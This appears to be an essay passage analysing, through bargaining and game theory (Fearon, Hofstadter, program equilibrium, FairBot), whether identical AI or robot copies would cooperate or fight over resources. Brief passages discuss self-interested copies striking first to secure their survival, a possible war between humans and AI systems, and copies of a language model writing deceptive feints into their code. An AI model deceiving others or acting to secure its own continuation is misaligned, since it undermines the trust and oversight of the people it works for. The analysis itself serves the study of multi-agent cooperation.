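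Hume mentions religious enthusiasts who tried to live this way, holding their goods in common until experience of "the returning or disguised selfishness of men" drove them back to separate property. Selfishness could return among AI copies if they drift away from their original objective. It could be disguised if a developer writes "work for the colony" in the instructions but has trained each robot on its own delivery count, so that the robot actually learned to raise that count.

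Hume also considered extreme want, as after a shipwreck, when people grab whatever will save them and the rules of property lapse. Own-share robots would be in that situation if a dead battery meant permanent shutdown, because B would have to accept its own end under a rule that always gave A the battery. Robots that aim at the total would face a sad decision about who gets the battery, but they would have no reason to fight over it.

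Copies also meet another of Hume's conditions for justice. He thought that rules of justice would have no place between people and creatures too weak to make people feel their resentment. Such creatures would have to rely on people's kindness. Robots with identical bodies are about equally strong, so if their interests do conflict, each has some reason to prefer rules to a struggle.

Abundance is harder to achieve than Hume's first example suggests. In the Mises Institute's *The Ethics and Economics of Private Property*, the economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe imagines Robinson Crusoe's island as the Garden of Eden. Crusoe and Friday could not come into conflict there over food or any other external good, but each would still have only one body, and they could not both stand on the same spot. *Political Economy and Political Philosophy Share a Source*, also from the Mises Institute, quotes Hoppe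 as saying that time would stay scarce too. His rule for Eden is that people may go wherever they like, as long as nobody else is already there.

Robots with unlimited batteries would still need such a rule, and it would not always be enough. Suppose A and B meet head-on in a tunnel too narrow for them to pass. Hoppe's rule forbids either to push into the space the other occupies, which prevents a collision but leaves them both stuck. One of them has to reverse, which would take A 2 minutes or B 5. If they want to minimise the total time lost, A reverses, but if each wants to save its own time, each has a reason to wait for the other to give way. Copies without bodies have a similar problem, since two of them can't use the same processor at the same moment. A colony can reduce this scarcity with wider tunnels and more processors, but it can't eliminate it as long as its members have to be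 somewhere.

### Opposed interests without a fight

Two own-share robots with one battery between them have opposed interests, but they don't yet have a good reason to fight. Suppose each has an even chance of winning, and each would lose 2 deliveries to damage whoever wins. On average, A would gain 1 delivery from a fight (half of 6, minus 2) and B would gain 0 (half of 4, minus 2). Both would do better to toss a coin for the battery, which would give A an average of 3 deliveries and B an average of 2.

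This is a general result. Powell (2006) pointed out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that a fight can be treated as a lottery that also harms both sides. Whatever the odds of winning, a lottery without fighting can give both sides the same chances without the harm. This works even for sides that enjoy a gamble, since the gamble is the same. But the odds have to reflect each side's strength. If A would win nine fights in ten, fighting would be worth 3.4 to it, so it would turn down a fair coin toss worth 3. It would accept a lottery that gave it nine tickets out of ten, worth 5.4, and B would also prefer this to a fight it would probably lose.

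So the puzzle is why anyone fights. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, put it in terms of two states dividing $100. Either can go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each, and both do better with any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31. More generally, let the prize be worth 1, let p be A's chance of winning, and let the costs of fighting be c_A and c_B. If neither side likes risk for its own sake, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between

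p − c_A and p + c_B

The gap between these limits is the sum of the two costs, so the more destructive a fight would be, the more room there is for a bargain. Fearon was writing about governments, but the calculation applies equally to robots with opposed interests. He examined three reasons why rational sides might fail to reach a bargain: the good can't be divided, each side has private information and a reason to misrepresent it, or one side can't commit to keeping the agreement. Running the same program affects each of these obstacles differently.

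### A battery that cannot be halved

Fearon finds indivisible goods the least convincing explanation for war, because there is usually some way to divide things. The sides can pay each other, trade one issue against another, take turns or draw lots. He notes that Mafia bosses have avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families. But he concedes that some solutions are available only in principle. When France and Prussia disagreed over which prince should take the Spanish throne, presumably nobody considered having the two candidates reign in alternate years.

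When each agent wants its own share, identical programs don't help much and may even do slight harm. Trading one issue against another works best between sides that value things differently. If one robot cared more about batteries and the other more about new wheels, each could take what it preferred. Two robots that both value a battery at exactly twice a set of wheels have less to trade, unless their situations differ.

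Powell went further than Fearon and argued that indivisibility is not a separate explanation. Since the sides can always draw lots, the obstacle must be that the loser may refuse to accept the result. In the battery example, suppose A loses the coin toss. If A accepts the result, it makes no deliveries, but if it attacks B, it can still expect 1, so it attacks. B can foresee this, so the coin toss is worth nothing to B, which gets 0 if it loses and a fight worth 0 if it wins. The agreement that gave them 3 and 2 therefore fails, though both know it is better than fighting.

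There are several ways to hold it together. The operator could fit a locked charging bay that opens only for the winner. If fighting cost each robot 3 deliveries instead of 2, A would gain nothing by attacking. Or the robots could take turns, one day each. Suppose that breaking the arrangement would mean fighting every day from then on, and that A values each day's deliveries at a fraction d of the previous day's. On one of B's days, A can respect the arrangement and get 0 today, 6 tomorrow, 0 the day after and so on, or it can attack and get 1 every day. Respecting the arrangement is better for A if

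6d / (1 + d) > 1

which is true whenever d is more than 0.2. Even a very impatient robot would wait its turn. This depends on both robots surviving a fight, so that a broken agreement has consequences later.

### What one robot cannot see in the other

Fearon took private information much more seriously. If both robots are sure they would win a fight, A expects a fight to be worth 4 and B expects it to be worth 2. A will then insist on having the battery for at least two thirds of the days and B for at least half, so no division of the days satisfies both.

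Fearon distinguishes two reasons, both relevant to copies, why opposing sides might each be sure of winning. They may have different information, or they may have the same information but reason differently about it because the problem is too complicated for them. Strictly rational agents would not disagree in the second way, though people do. Copies of a program nearly eliminate this second kind of disagreement, even if they aren't particularly rational, because they apply the same methods, mistakes included, to whatever data they have. This is a solid argument for the harmony claim.

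But A and B still have different data. A knows the state of its own motors but not of B's, so even if they agree on the odds, A may not know how much damage a fight would do to B. Suppose A can make one offer, a share of the battery days, and B will fight if the offer is too low. If B is fragile, it would lose 2 to damage and a fight would be worth 0 to it, so it will give way even if offered nothing. If B is sturdy, it would lose only 0.4 and a fight would be worth 1.6, so it will insist on 40 per cent of the days. Offering 40 per cent guarantees A 3.6 deliveries a day. Offering nothing gets A 6 if B is fragile, but leads to a fight worth 1 to A if B is sturdy. Offering nothing is better on average if the chance that B is fragile is above 52 per cent. If that chance is 60 per cent, a perfectly rational A will offer nothing and accept a 40 per cent risk of a fight that both would rather avoid.

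A could ask B whether it is sturdy, but B would say yes either way, because a sturdy robot gets a better offer. As Fearon shows, A therefore learns nothing from the answer. Running the same program doesn't solve this. A may know exactly how B decides what to say, since A would decide the same way, but that only tells A that B would claim to be sturdy whether or not it was. To convince A, B has to do something that a fragile robot could not or would not do, such as haul a very heavy load. Fearon notes that states often send such signals by mobilising troops or making public threats, which themselves make war more likely.

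Even a side that wants peace may be unable to reveal what it knows. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan's leaders knew much better than Russia's how the two armies compared. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance of winning, while the Russians were confident of victory and refused to compromise. If Japan had said its army was good, the Russians would have had no reason to believe it, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely. Robots have an advantage over states if their operator fits each one with a gauge that broadcasts its condition and that the robot can't tamper with.

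But better information doesn't always bring peace. Powell notes that private information is a poor explanation for long wars, since the sides learn about each other as they fight. Of 123 civil wars that started between 1945 and 1999, seventy lasted at least five years. He also argues that Britain went to war in 1939 because it had become more certain about Hitler and concluded that no concession it was willing to make would satisfy him. Two copies that understood each other completely could still be unable to settle if neither could trust the other to keep an agreement.

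### Promises between copies

Fearon's example of a commitment problem is a pair of gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but without a sheriff neither can guarantee that he will leave the other alone. They know each other's motives perfectly, so there is no misunderstanding to clear up. Repeated dealings don't help either, because a gunslinger who trusts the wrong person once may be killed before he can retaliate.

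Robots would be in this position if striking first gave a large enough advantage. Suppose that whichever robot attacks first is certain to win. A can then get 4 by attacking, and B can get 2. These are the same figures as when both robots were overconfident, and again no division of the days satisfies them both. The difference is that neither robot is now mistaken about anything. In Fearon's notation, let p_f be A's chance of winning if it strikes first and p_s its chance if it strikes second. No agreement can hold without outside enforcement if

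p_f − p_s > c_A + c_B

that is, if the advantage of surprise is greater than the combined costs of fighting. He doubted that this had often been true of states, and thought it more likely that the advantage of striking first narrows the range of possible bargains and makes other problems worse. It could easily be true of software, if one copy can delete another in a moment at almost no cost.

A shift in power creates a similar problem. Suppose A is due to get a stronger arm next week. It can promise not to take advantage of the arm, but once it has the arm it will have no reason to keep the promise, and B may do better to attack now. Powell derives a simple condition for this. If fighting destroys a fraction f of the prize and one side's chance of winning is about to rise by Δ, the other side prefers to attack at once, provided it cares enough about the future, when

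Δ(1 − f) > f

If a fight would destroy a fifth of the prize, the threshold is a rise of 25 percentage points. B should therefore attack if A's chance of winning is about to go from 50 to 80 per cent. Fearon stresses that B fears the peace terms it would later have to accept, rather than a later attack.

A shared program does not by itself make promises binding, but it makes some remedies easier. If an operator gives every robot the stronger arm on the same night, the balance of power between them does not change. If the arms arrive one at a time, a robot can give its new arm away because their bodies are interchangeable. Fearon notes that a rising state can likewise have a reason to transfer some of its new strength to a rival, to avoid being attacked. Conflict would be more likely in colonies whose members receive their upgrades in stages.

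In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the same bargaining theory to a possible war between people and advanced AI systems. He expects bargaining to go badly because the two sides would analyse information differently, AI capabilities might grow suddenly, and the sides would share few "focal points", obvious features such as cities or borders on which they could base limits to the fighting. Among other remedies, he proposes making AI systems more like people. By that reasoning, copies of one system have a better chance of peace with each other than with us, since they analyse information alike and a rule that seems obvious to one will probably seem obvious to all.

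Goldstein also lists "a swarm of identical, less powerful agents acting in concert" among the forms the AI side might take. He doesn't ask what would keep the swarm together, but he says that the make-up of the agents matters less than the structure of the game they are playing, which also applies inside the swarm. Copies that all aim at the swarm's success have no motive to fight each other, but copies that each aim at their own survival are in the gunslingers' position as soon as computers to run on are scarce and striking first gives an advantage. Each can then predict the other's temptation to strike unusually accurately, because it has the same temptation.

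## Check whether identical reasoning makes self-interested copies cooperate

If two identical robots are both tempted to strike, they will also make the same decision about whether to do it. This might bring peace even between robots that care only about their own deliveries. If both are certain to make the same choice, neither can take advantage of the other, and each does best by making the choice that gives it the better result when both make it.

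Suppose rubble blocks the track again, but with different numbers. A and B must each decide, without contacting the other, whether to help clear it. If both help, each makes 3 deliveries that day. If neither helps, each makes 1. If only one helps, it spends the whole day clearing rubble and makes none, while the other makes 5.

| | B clears | B leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| **A clears** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
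| **A leaves it** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Clearing the rubble is cooperating, and leaving it to the other robot is defecting.

### Three against one

In *Metamagical Themas*, a collection of his Scientific American columns, Hofstadter (1985) used the same payoffs in dollars. He argued that if reasoning alone determines what to do, everyone who reasons correctly will make the same choice. Two schoolchildren at opposite ends of the country who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, although neither influences the other. His argument rules out the outcomes in which the players choose differently, so each player only has to compare $3 for mutual cooperation with $1 for mutual defection. Hofstadter called players superrational if they reason this way and rely on each other to do the same.

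The opposing argument takes B's choice as given. If B clears the rubble, A gets 5 by leaving it and 3 by helping. If B leaves it, A gets 1 by leaving it too and 0 by clearing it alone. Leaving the rubble is better for A in both cases (in game theory terms, defecting dominates cooperating), so A should leave it without needing to predict what B will do.

Hofstadter put the question to twenty friends, each of whom made a single choice that applied to all nineteen others. Fourteen defected. One of them, Sidney Nagel, lost sleep because he wanted to cooperate but couldn't justify it. He reasoned that nothing he did would affect the others' choices, so he might as well treat them as fixed. The defectors earned $43 each and the cooperators $15, but each friend would have earned $57 if all twenty had cooperated. Hofstadter's friends were not copies of one another, though, so they had good reason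 to doubt that they would all choose alike.

Decision theorists can agree that exact copies in identical situations will make the same choice, but they disagree about whether that is a reason to cooperate. Evidential decision theory judges an act by the outcome one can expect given that one does it, so it compares 3 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection and recommends cooperating. Causal decision theory counts only what the act causes, and since A's choice has no effect on B's, it recommends defecting. Functional decision theory, a more recent proposal, treats the decision as the output of a procedure that both copies run and asks which output would be best, which again favours cooperating. According to *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023), philosophers have argued over the causal and evidential theories since 1969 without settling the matter.

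Hofstadter thought his argument held even if the other players' answers were already in sealed envelopes. If all the players were solving the same division problem, one who corrected a mistake would not change the answers in the other envelopes, but would change their mind about what those answers were. A causal decision theorist can accept all of this and still object that becoming more confident that the others cooperated does not increase a player's winnings.

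The harmony claim requires copies that reason in the cooperative way, whichever side of this dispute is right. Two copies that both follow causal decision theory will make the same choice, but that choice will be to defect. Developers also don't simply install a decision theory. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite work in which one common form of trial-and-error learning produced agents that behaved more as causal theory recommends, and other work in which different methods led to evidential behaviour. For language models, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) quotes an Anthropic evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7 that found more capable models more favourable to evidential theory. This gives the harmony claim some support, although a model's attitude to a theory may not determine what it does when a battery is at stake.

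Copies also may not choose alike, even with identical inputs, if chance plays a part in each one's output. Suppose each robot independently cooperates with the same probability p. Its average payoff is

3p² + 5p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 3p − p²

which rises from 1 when p is 0 to 3 when p is 1. As Hofstadter noted, superrational players therefore have no use for dice in this game. But that depends on the payoffs. If a lone defector made 7 deliveries instead of 5, the average would be 1 + 5p − 3p², which is highest when p is five sixths. The robots would then do slightly better by each leaving the rubble now and then, because one robot working while the other delivers would produce more in total than both working.

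### Letting copies read each other's code

Even a causal decision theorist can have reason to cooperate if each robot reads the other's program before acting. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) used the fact that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. He imagined players who each submit a program to act for them, and he considered a program that cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

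If the owners of A and B both submit this program, each gets 3. If one owner submits a different program, the other's program defects, and the owner who switched gets at most 1. Neither owner can gain by switching alone, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, which Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium. The dominance argument fails here because B's action depends on the text of A's program, so A's owner can't treat B's action as fixed.

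Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, because neither owner would gain by replacing only their own program. Tennenholtz also proved that programs that check each other's text can sustain any outcome the game allows, as long as each player gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. So reading code makes cooperation possible but doesn't ensure it. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that the theory describes how owners choose programs but doesn't explain how an agent would reason its own way to such an arrangement.

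Matching text exactly is also fragile. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch pointed out that two such programs will defect against each other if one contains an extra comment, even though comments don't affect what a program does. If the operator of the mine updated fifty robots on Monday and the other fifty on Tuesday, the updated robots and the rest would defect against each other for a day.

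Comparing less of the program creates the opposite problem, because agents with conflicting goals can pass. The two agents that haggled over the folding bike would have passed a check of their weights, even though their instructions gave them opposing goals. A safe check has to cover everything that could affect the choice, including instructions and memory, but no two robots would pass it once each had its own memory.

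In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) replaced the comparison of texts with a proof about behaviour. Their program FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. As long as those axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

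It is less obvious what two FairBots do, since each seems to need the other to cooperate first. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, gives the answer. It says that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", the system can also prove the statement itself. Let P be "A cooperates with B" and Q be "B cooperates with A", where A and B both run FairBot.

1. If P is provable, B finds the proof and cooperates, so Q is true.
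2. If Q is provable, A finds the proof and cooperates, so P is true.
3. If "P and Q" is provable, each half is provable, so by the first two steps "P and Q" is true.
4. The system can prove step 3, so by Löb's theorem it can prove "P and Q". Both robots find the proof and cooperate.

The argument doesn't require A and B to have the same text. Barasz and colleagues show that two versions of FairBot still cooperate when they are written in different programming languages, and even when they use different systems of logic. This repairs Tennenholtz's equilibrium, but it also weakens the link between peace and sameness, because cooperation depends on each program being able to establish what the other will do. Two quite different programs can do this, while copies of a program that always defects can also do it and still defect.

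FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, earning 3 when it could have earned 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a fault and designed PrudentBot to correct it. Before cooperating, PrudentBot also requires proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. It cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against programs that always cooperate. In a colony of PrudentBots, the others would therefore exploit a robot whose program had drifted towards cooperating with everyone.

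Real programs can't search for proofs forever, but the result still holds if they search only up to a certain proof length, provided the limit is high enough. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) wrote out the theory for programs with such limits in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, using Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. They also studied programs that get only partial information about each other, such as which family of models the other belongs to. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more information increased both the amount of cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain and the amount that emerged when more successful programs became more common over time.

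A program can also learn what another will do by simulating it instead of proving it. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a much simpler program, which cooperates outright with a small probability, say 1 per cent, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its action. If both robots use it, each simulation usually starts another, but the chain is certain to end eventually in an outright "cooperate", which every program in the chain then copies, so both robots cooperate. An opponent that always defects gets 5 in 1 per cent of games and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.04, so it would have done better to cooperate. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that programs of this type respond identically to any two programs that behave identically, so a stray comment in the code does no harm. At 1 per cent,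 the chain averages a hundred steps, which takes trivial compute for a short program but a lot for a large language model.

Language models can also read a program's code and judge whether it will cooperate, without a proof. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time after the researchers removed comments and revealing class names.

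That kind of accuracy might be enough. Suppose each robot cooperates when it reads the other's program as cooperative, and each independently misreads a cooperative program 12 per cent of the time. With p at 0.88, the formula above gives each an average of 2.87. A program that always defected and was misread as cooperative 12 per cent of the time would average only 1.48. But the strategies in the test were short programs written by humans, and nobody can read the weights of a large model in this way. An author that expects others to read its code can also write it to mislead them. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play each other, the copies told to deceive put feints into their code, but they did not do much better than their opponents.

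### How alike the copies have to be

Measuring how similar two agents are is an option between requiring an exact match and requiring a full proof. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld and co-authors, 2022) studies this approach. Each player's policy receives a single number reflecting how much the two policies differ, and it can cooperate if the number is below a threshold and defect if it is above. A player who switches to always defecting makes the policies differ more, and may lose the other's cooperation. The players need not be identical or understand each other's code, but the measure must pick up the relevant differences, since two robots could share 99.9 per cent of their instructions and differ only on which of them gets the battery.

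Kundu and colleagues worked out how much similarity is enough if agents reason in the evidential way. Let b be the chance that, if A changes its choice, B changes in the same way, and otherwise B stays put. When b is 0, this gives the ordinary Nash equilibrium. When b is 1, the agents are exact copies, and each must pick whatever is best for it when all of them do the same. In the rubble game, suppose both robots intend to cooperate and A considers defecting. It can expect

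b × 1 + (1 − b) × 5 = 5 − 4b

which beats the 3 it gets by cooperating only if b is below one half. So two robots need to be only moderately alike. On the gloomier assumption that a B that doesn't match A does the opposite, cooperating pays 3b and defecting 5 − 4b, and b has to be above five sevenths.

Cooperation becomes harder with more robots. If a robot has a similarity of one half to each of two other players, the chance that both follow is a quarter. Kundu and colleagues prove a limit on how far agents in such an equilibrium can fall short of the best result open to identical players. This limit grows with the number of agents. For a hundred robots that are each 99 per cent similar to every other, it allows a shortfall of up to 63 per cent of the gap between a robot's best and worst possible payoffs. That is a worst case, and in many games the agents would do far better.

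Similarity can also spread doubt. Hofstadter describes a game, invented by his friend Bob Wolf, in which twenty people each sit in front of a button. Anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. Holding back seems the obvious choice at first, but a player may wonder whether one of the others will waver, notice that this thought has made them waver too, and conclude that all twenty are probably having it. If each of the others holds back with probability r, holding back is worth $1,000 × r¹⁹ on average, which is more than $100 only if r is above about 89 per cent. With a hundred players, r would have to be above about 98 per cent. Hofstadter thought cleverer players would panic sooner. Copies would panic together, so if one robot in a colony has grounds for a small doubt, all of them may have the same grounds.

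Exact copies avoid that problem, but Kundu and colleagues note that they are rare in practice, since even the numerical precision and the surrounding software have to match. A similarity score can also mislead. Several of the models they tested cooperated because of scores that supposedly came from random coin tosses.

### Two copies and one battery

In the rubble game, choosing alike leads to the best outcome the robots can share, but it leads to a worse one when they need to do different things. Suppose A and B both reach the last charged battery, and each must decide at once whether to take it. A robot that takes it alone gains 4, and a robot that yields gets 0. If both try to take it, they struggle and each loses 2.

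| | B takes | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes** | −2, −2 | 4, 0 |
| **A yields** | 0, 4 | 0, 0 |

If the robots are certain to act alike, they get −2 if both take the battery and 0 if both yield. The superrational choice is to yield, so the battery stays on the shelf even though both robots want it.

They can do better by leaving it to chance. If each independently takes the battery with probability p, it gets 4 when it takes the battery and the other yields, and loses 2 when both take it. Its average payoff is

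4p(1 − p) − 2p² = 4p − 6p²

which is highest when p is one third and is then worth two thirds of a delivery. As exact copies, they can do no better than this if they have to follow the same rule and have nothing to tell them apart. Taking turns would give each robot 4 and 0 on alternate days, an average of 2, or three times as much.

Without superrational reasoning, the robots would do even worse. In the Nash equilibrium where both take the battery with the same probability q, each must expect the same payoff from taking it as from yielding. Taking is worth 4 − 6q and yielding is worth 0, so q must be two thirds, and the average payoff is 0.

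| Each robot takes the battery with probability | Exactly one takes it | Both grab it | Neither takes it | Average payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (superrational) | 4 in 9 | 1 in 9 | 4 in 9 | 2/3 |
| 2/3 (Nash equilibrium) | 4 in 9 | 4 in 9 | 1 in 9 | 0 |

The battery gets used equally often in both cases. Superrational robots do better because they replace three quarters of the fights with occasions when neither takes the battery. Identical reasoning therefore makes the copies much more peaceful, but they still fight one time in nine and leave the battery unused four times in nine.

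The result also holds only if it is better for someone to take the battery than for nobody to take it. Kundu and colleagues use a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the first gains 1 and the second loses 1. If they crash, each loses 10. Identical drivers should both swerve every time, because one driver's gain is only the other's loss. Copies can therefore avoid conflict without choosing at random when they compete over rank or right of way, where a win produces nothing, but not when they compete over a battery that does useful work.

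With more robots, chance becomes a poor way to pick one. Hofstadter imagined twenty people who can each claim a billion dollars by sending a telegram, but only if nobody else does. If they all send one with the same probability, the best probability is one in twenty, and exactly one telegram then arrives about 38 per cent of the time. For a hundred robots, the best success rate would be about 37 per cent.

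Hofstadter also considered a common objection, that a player whose die comes up "yield" has no chance of winning by obeying it and so might as well ignore it. In the battery game the temptation is even stronger. If B takes the battery only one time in three, A can expect 2 from grabbing it and 0 from obeying the die. But if A's reasoning leads it to ignore the die, B's does too, and they are back to fighting every time. Hofstadter answered that anyone who would ignore a bad roll never really decided to roll. For players who don't trust themselves, he suggested a button that rolls the die and acts on the result at once, so they can't back out.

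Identical programs can take turns if they can tell the robots apart. Tennenholtz's programs could look up which player they were acting for, so the same program could have robot 1 take the battery on odd days and robot 2 on even days, and have either robot grab it every day if the other's program was different. A robot that abandoned the plan would get at most 0 instead of an average of 2. The same method would work if both robots ran a program that permanently favored robot 1 by giving it the battery every day, since robot 2 could get no more than 0 by switching to a different program.

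### When one copy already has the battery

Now suppose A got there first and already has the battery in its chassis. A has to decide whether to give it up and B whether to try to seize it, so they no longer face the same decision. Superrational reasoning worked because A could infer from its own choice what B would do in the same position. If A now decides to be generous, it can infer that B would be generous if B had the battery, but B doesn't have it. A would lose 4 and get nothing back. Even under evidential decision theory, A should keep the battery if the robots will meet only once.

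This gap appears in the theory. Fourny (2017) formally defined superrational solutions, calling them "Hofstadter equilibria". The paper linked them to other work on players whose choices depend on each other, but only for symmetric games, where all players are in the same position. The similarity equilibrium of Kundu and colleagues is also limited to symmetric games. Conitzer and Oesterheld list cooperation between near-copies in complex, asymmetric situations as a problem for future work.

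They do describe a case in which unequal copies might cooperate because one of them can't tell whether it is in a simulation. One player can send $10 to another. The money triples on the way, and the second player, who now has $30, can send some back or keep it all. If the first player expects to get nothing back, it sends nothing. But suppose it can simulate the second player's program before deciding. When the second player finds $30 in its account, it can't be sure that it isn't in the simulation. If it is, and it keeps everything, the first player will send nothing to the real second player. Depending on how likely it thinks it is to be in the simulation, the second player may do better to send half back. Copies are well placed to use this method because each already has the other's program, though a convincing simulation would also need the other's memory and camera feed.

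A more general remedy is for the robots to agree on a rule before they know who will be in which position. Suppose each of the two robots has an even chance of being the one to find a spare power cell tomorrow. The finder can keep the cell and make 6 extra deliveries, or split the charge so that each robot makes 4 extra. Each robot would average 3 extra deliveries if the rule were that finders keep the cell, but would be certain of 4 if the rule were that they share it. Both robots therefore prefer the sharing rule, however selfish they are.

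The same reasoning applies to the whole colony. If each of a hundred robots has an equal chance of ending up in any position, its expected number of deliveries is the colony's total divided by a hundred, so a rule that raises the total raises every robot's expected number. Before the robots know their positions, their own-share objectives therefore rank the possible rules the same way a shared-outcome objective would.

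But this agreement has the same weakness as the coin toss for the battery, because the robot that finds the cell then compares 6 with 4 and wishes it had never agreed. Hofstadter thought that a superrational player would keep to a decision after a bad roll, and one could say the same of the finder. But the robots that ignored their dice brought disaster on themselves because their twins did the same. A finder that breaks its word loses nothing unless it will one day need another robot to keep the same promise. So something has to enforce the rule, such as a part of the program that the robot can't rewrite.

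If robot A could lock itself into always taking the battery and prove this to robot B, B would do best to yield. But B can reason the same way, and if both copies lock themselves in at the same moment, they will fight. Deciding whether to make such a commitment is therefore like deciding whether to take the battery. Conditional commitments work better. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the everyday example of legal contracts, in which each party binds itself only if the other does.

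Conditional commitments can help even after the robots have learned things they would rather keep private. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* extends program equilibrium to players with private information, using programs whose disclosures and actions both depend on the other players' programs. A fragile robot could then disclose its weakness only if the other robot's program would not exploit it.

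This works best if the robots commit early. An operator who restores every robot from the same saved state each night could have them adopt a rule at start-up, before their cameras come on. Robots that keep their memories find it harder to agree. If A remembers that it works the richer seam and estimates its chance of finding the cell as r, it expects 6r from keeping what it finds and 4 from sharing, so it has no reason to agree to the rule when r is above two thirds.

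## Check whether agents with one goal can fit their actions together

An operator can avoid the need for promises by giving every robot the colony's total deliveries as its objective. Suppose the robots also have the same information. Each outcome then has the same value for every robot, so none can gain from another's loss. But each robot controls only its own body, and the total depends on what they all do.

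The robots sometimes have to do the same thing, such as when two of them must meet at one crate, and sometimes different things, such as when two of them reach a door wide enough for only one. Running the same program usually helps them meet at the crate, but makes it harder for one to wait while the other goes through the door.

### Both High or both Low

Game theorists study the problem of matching with a game called Hi-Lo. Two robots each choose High or Low without contacting each other.

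| | B chooses High | B chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses High** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **A chooses Low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

High seems the obvious choice. *Theories of Team Agency* (Gold and Sugden, 2007) reports that the overwhelming majority of people choose it in experiments, even when the options have neutral names. But standard game theory doesn't explain why. It assumes that each player does whatever is best given what it expects of the other. If A thinks B will choose High with probability p, High is worth 10p to A and Low is worth 1 − p, so A should choose High if p is above one eleventh. The theory doesn't determine p, because what B will do depends on what B expects of A, which depends on what A expects of B. So both robots can settle on Low, just as they could on the smaller ore crate.

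Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, found the same gap in act-utilitarianism, the theory that an act is right if nothing else the agent could do would have better consequences. He imagined two agents, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button. The payoffs are the same as for the crates, with 10 units if both push, 6 if neither does and 0 if only one does. If neither pushes, both have acted rightly according to the theory, yet the outcome is 4 units worse than if both had pushed.

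The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued, about a similar case, that rational, well-meaning agents who know they are on the same side will choose the best combination. Regan replied that the absence of conflict doesn't explain how they coordinate. The same reply applies to the argument that copies will work well together because they have nothing to fight over. It doesn't help if Whiff and Poof agree beforehand to push, because if both break the agreement, each has still done the best it could, given what the other did.

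If each agent assumes the other is equally likely to push or hold back, both will push, since pushing is then worth 5 on average and holding back is worth 3. But this method works only by luck. Regan changed one number, so that the outcome is worth 5 if Whiff alone pushes and still 0 if Poof alone does. Whiff now expects 7.5 from pushing and 3 from holding back, so it pushes. Poof expects 5 from pushing and 5.5 from holding back, so it holds back. Because their positions differ, the same reasoning leads them to different choices, and they end up with 5, which is worse than if they had both pushed or both held back.

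Bacharach (2006), in *The Hi-Lo Paradox*, Sugden and others think the trouble lies in the question each player asks. A player who asks "What should I do?" gets no answer in Hi-Lo, but one who asks "What should we do?" can answer "both choose High" and then do its part. This is called team reasoning. According to Gold and Sugden, a player can reason this way only if both players see themselves as members of the pair and want the pair's payoff to be as high as possible, and one combination is better than all the others. All of this must also be common knowledge, meaning that each player knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

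These are strong conditions, and a team reasoner whose partner doesn't meet them may push its button alone and get nothing. Regan's own remedy guards against this by having each agent first find out who else is willing and able to cooperate, and then do its part in the best plan for that group, given what everyone outside it will do. If Poof will never push, Whiff is a group of one and should hold back. Hayward argues in *Doing Our "Best"?* that utilitarians should accept individual reasons and team reasons as equally fundamental, because altruists who follow only individual reasons often do worse together than those who reason as a team.

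Hi-Lo is much easier for copies than for strangers. Two deterministic copies with the same inputs can't mismatch, so they will either both choose High and get 10 or both choose Low and get 1. A robot that knows this can easily choose High. The dispute between causal and evidential decision theory hardly matters here, because a robot that expects its twin to choose High does best by choosing High too.

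But identical copies won't necessarily choose High. If each robot independently chooses High with probability p, each gets 10p² + (1 − p)² on average. This is 10 when p is 1 and 1 when p is 0, but as p rises from 0 it falls to 0.91 at one eleventh and stays below 1 until p reaches two elevenths. So if the robots start at Low, choosing High slightly more often lowers their average payoff. A training method that makes small changes and keeps only those that help could leave every copy at Low.

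### Why identical robots get stuck at a door

Suppose two robots arrive at opposite sides of a narrow door at the same moment. They run the same deterministic program, and each sees the same thing, a robot facing it across a doorway.

1. Both robots start in the same state.
2. Because their states and programs match, they make the same move and send the same message.
3. Each therefore sees the same move and receives the same message.
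4. Because their states and what they have just taken in still match, they go into the same next state.
5. The argument then starts again at step 2, and it never stops applying.

The robots either both go and collide, or both wait. Having them offer each other the right of way doesn't help, because if each is programmed to offer and to accept the other's offer, both offer and then both accept.

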